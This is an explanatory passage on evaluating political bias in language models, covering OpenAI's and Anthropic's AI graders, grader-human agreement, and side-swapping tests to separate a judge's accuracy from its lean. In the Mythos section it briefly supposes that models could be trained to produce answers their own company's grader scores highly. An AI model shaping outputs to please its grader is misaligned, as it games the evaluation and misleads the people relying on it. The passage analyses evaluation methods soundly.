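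### How OpenAI and Anthropic grade political answers

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. A model called GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checked whether the answers dismissed the user's view, amplified the user's slant, offered political opinions as the model's own, covered only one side, or refused without a good reason.

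OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses had nothing to do with politics. If 1% of them were political, a number chosen only for illustration, up to 1% of political responses could show signs of bias.

OpenAI checked the grader using reference answers it had written to illustrate its own standard of objectivity. This shows whether the grader applies the company's standard, but not whether people in both parties would consider that standard fair. The post gives no figure for how often the grader agreed with human raters.

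Anthropic tested models for political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair written from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged other views, and whether the model refused. It rated 94% of its own response pairs as even-handed, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

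The grader agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs they both graded for even-handedness, and with another Claude model on 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other on 85%. Much of the agreement between the AI graders could be due to chance, because most pairs passed. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time.

In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders GPT-5 and Claude differed on pairs in which one response was neutral but avoided the request, for example by noting only that the issue was complex. GPT-5 sometimes passed these pairs, while Claude failed them because it gave more weight to whether both responses were equally substantive. The graders disagreed most over Llama 4. So even when judges apply the same written rule, their interpretations of it can change a model's score considerably.

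Anthropic used the same test in September 2026 and reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was even-handed on 98.3% of pairs, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The newer model refused 2.1% of the political prompts, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5. A Claude model again did the grading. The improvement may be real, but a company that trains and grades its models by similar principles could also be training them to give answers that its grader scores highly. Abboud and colleagues avoided this problem by not testing any Claude models.

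Even-handedness can also conflict with accuracy. Anthropic's grader looks for similar strength of evidence in both responses. If one user asks for evidence that a policy works, another asks for evidence that it doesn't, and most good studies find that it works, an accurate model should give the first user the stronger case.

### Checking a grader against people

Evaluating an AI grader by comparing it with human labels can reward the grader for sharing the raters' bias. Suppose a panel of raters labels 100 political answers and gets 10 wrong, always in favour of its own party. A grader that makes no mistakes agrees with the panel on 90 answers, while one that has learned the panel's bias agrees on all 100, so a developer who chooses the grader with the highest agreement picks the biased one.

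Training a judge on human labels has the same weakness, because it would pass on any partisan lean in the labels. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found that such training made models rely less on superficial cues and brought their judgments of news articles closer to people's.

AI judges can also influence people who see the AI's verdict first. While developing their test, Abboud and colleagues showed annotators an earlier AI judge's scores, and the annotators accepted 80.6% of them. This inflated agreement, so the researchers also had two people score 50 pairs without seeing any AI scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.75 between the two people and 0.50 between Claude and the two people. Half of the pairs were chosen because the AI judges had disagreed most on them. On the other half, chosen at random, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69.

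Those two people saw the countries' real names, so they could have shared a bias with Claude. A better check would use questions with known answers, half of them unwelcome to Democrats and half to Republicans. For questions without known answers, a developer could report separately how often the grader agrees with Democrats and with Republicans. A grader that agreed much more often with one party would need further testing, although that party might be right more often.

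### Swapping the sides

Swapping the sides in an item is a much better test of bias for an AI judge than for a person. A person who has judged one version will recognise the other, but a model can judge each in a fresh session. The developer can therefore measure the bias of a single judge, not only a group's average.

If the developer does this with thousands of items like the rifle-ban example, the earlier formula for a rater's choice separates the judge's ability to recognise quality, q, from its lean, b:

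log-odds of choosing the accurate answer when it suits supporters = q + b

log-odds of choosing the accurate answer when it suits opponents = q − b

Suppose the judge picks the accurate answer 75% of the time when it suits supporters and 71% when it suits opponents. The log-odds are about 1.10 and 0.90, so q is 1.0 and b is 0.1, less than half the lean of 0.25 that seems typical for people on factual questions. With 10,000 different items in each version, the margin of error on the 4-point gap would be at most about 1.2 points. Repeating one item 10,000 times would be much less informative, because the judge would give nearly the same answer each time.

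The developer also needs to know how much the judge's scores vary for other reasons. When Abboud and colleagues only reworded the opening line of a prompt about countries in conflict or tension, the judge gave the two analyses an average inconsistency score of 2.54, compared with 3.78 when they swapped the countries. Only the difference of 1.24 can be due to the swap. The order of presentation also mattered. Claude gave the same total score in both orders for only 44% of pairs, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the scores.

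Swapping can't reveal an error that affects both sides equally. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that all three models it tested as annotators softened strong political judgments towards neutral labels. A judge that did this equally to left-wing and right-wing answers would show no gap, but would still miss extreme answers from either side.

If the judge shows a gap, the developer can correct for it without retraining. Averaging the log-odds from the two versions of an item gives ((q + b) + (q − b)) / 2 = q, so the lean cancels. This works only if the accurate answer is equally good in both versions and the judge leans equally strongly in each.
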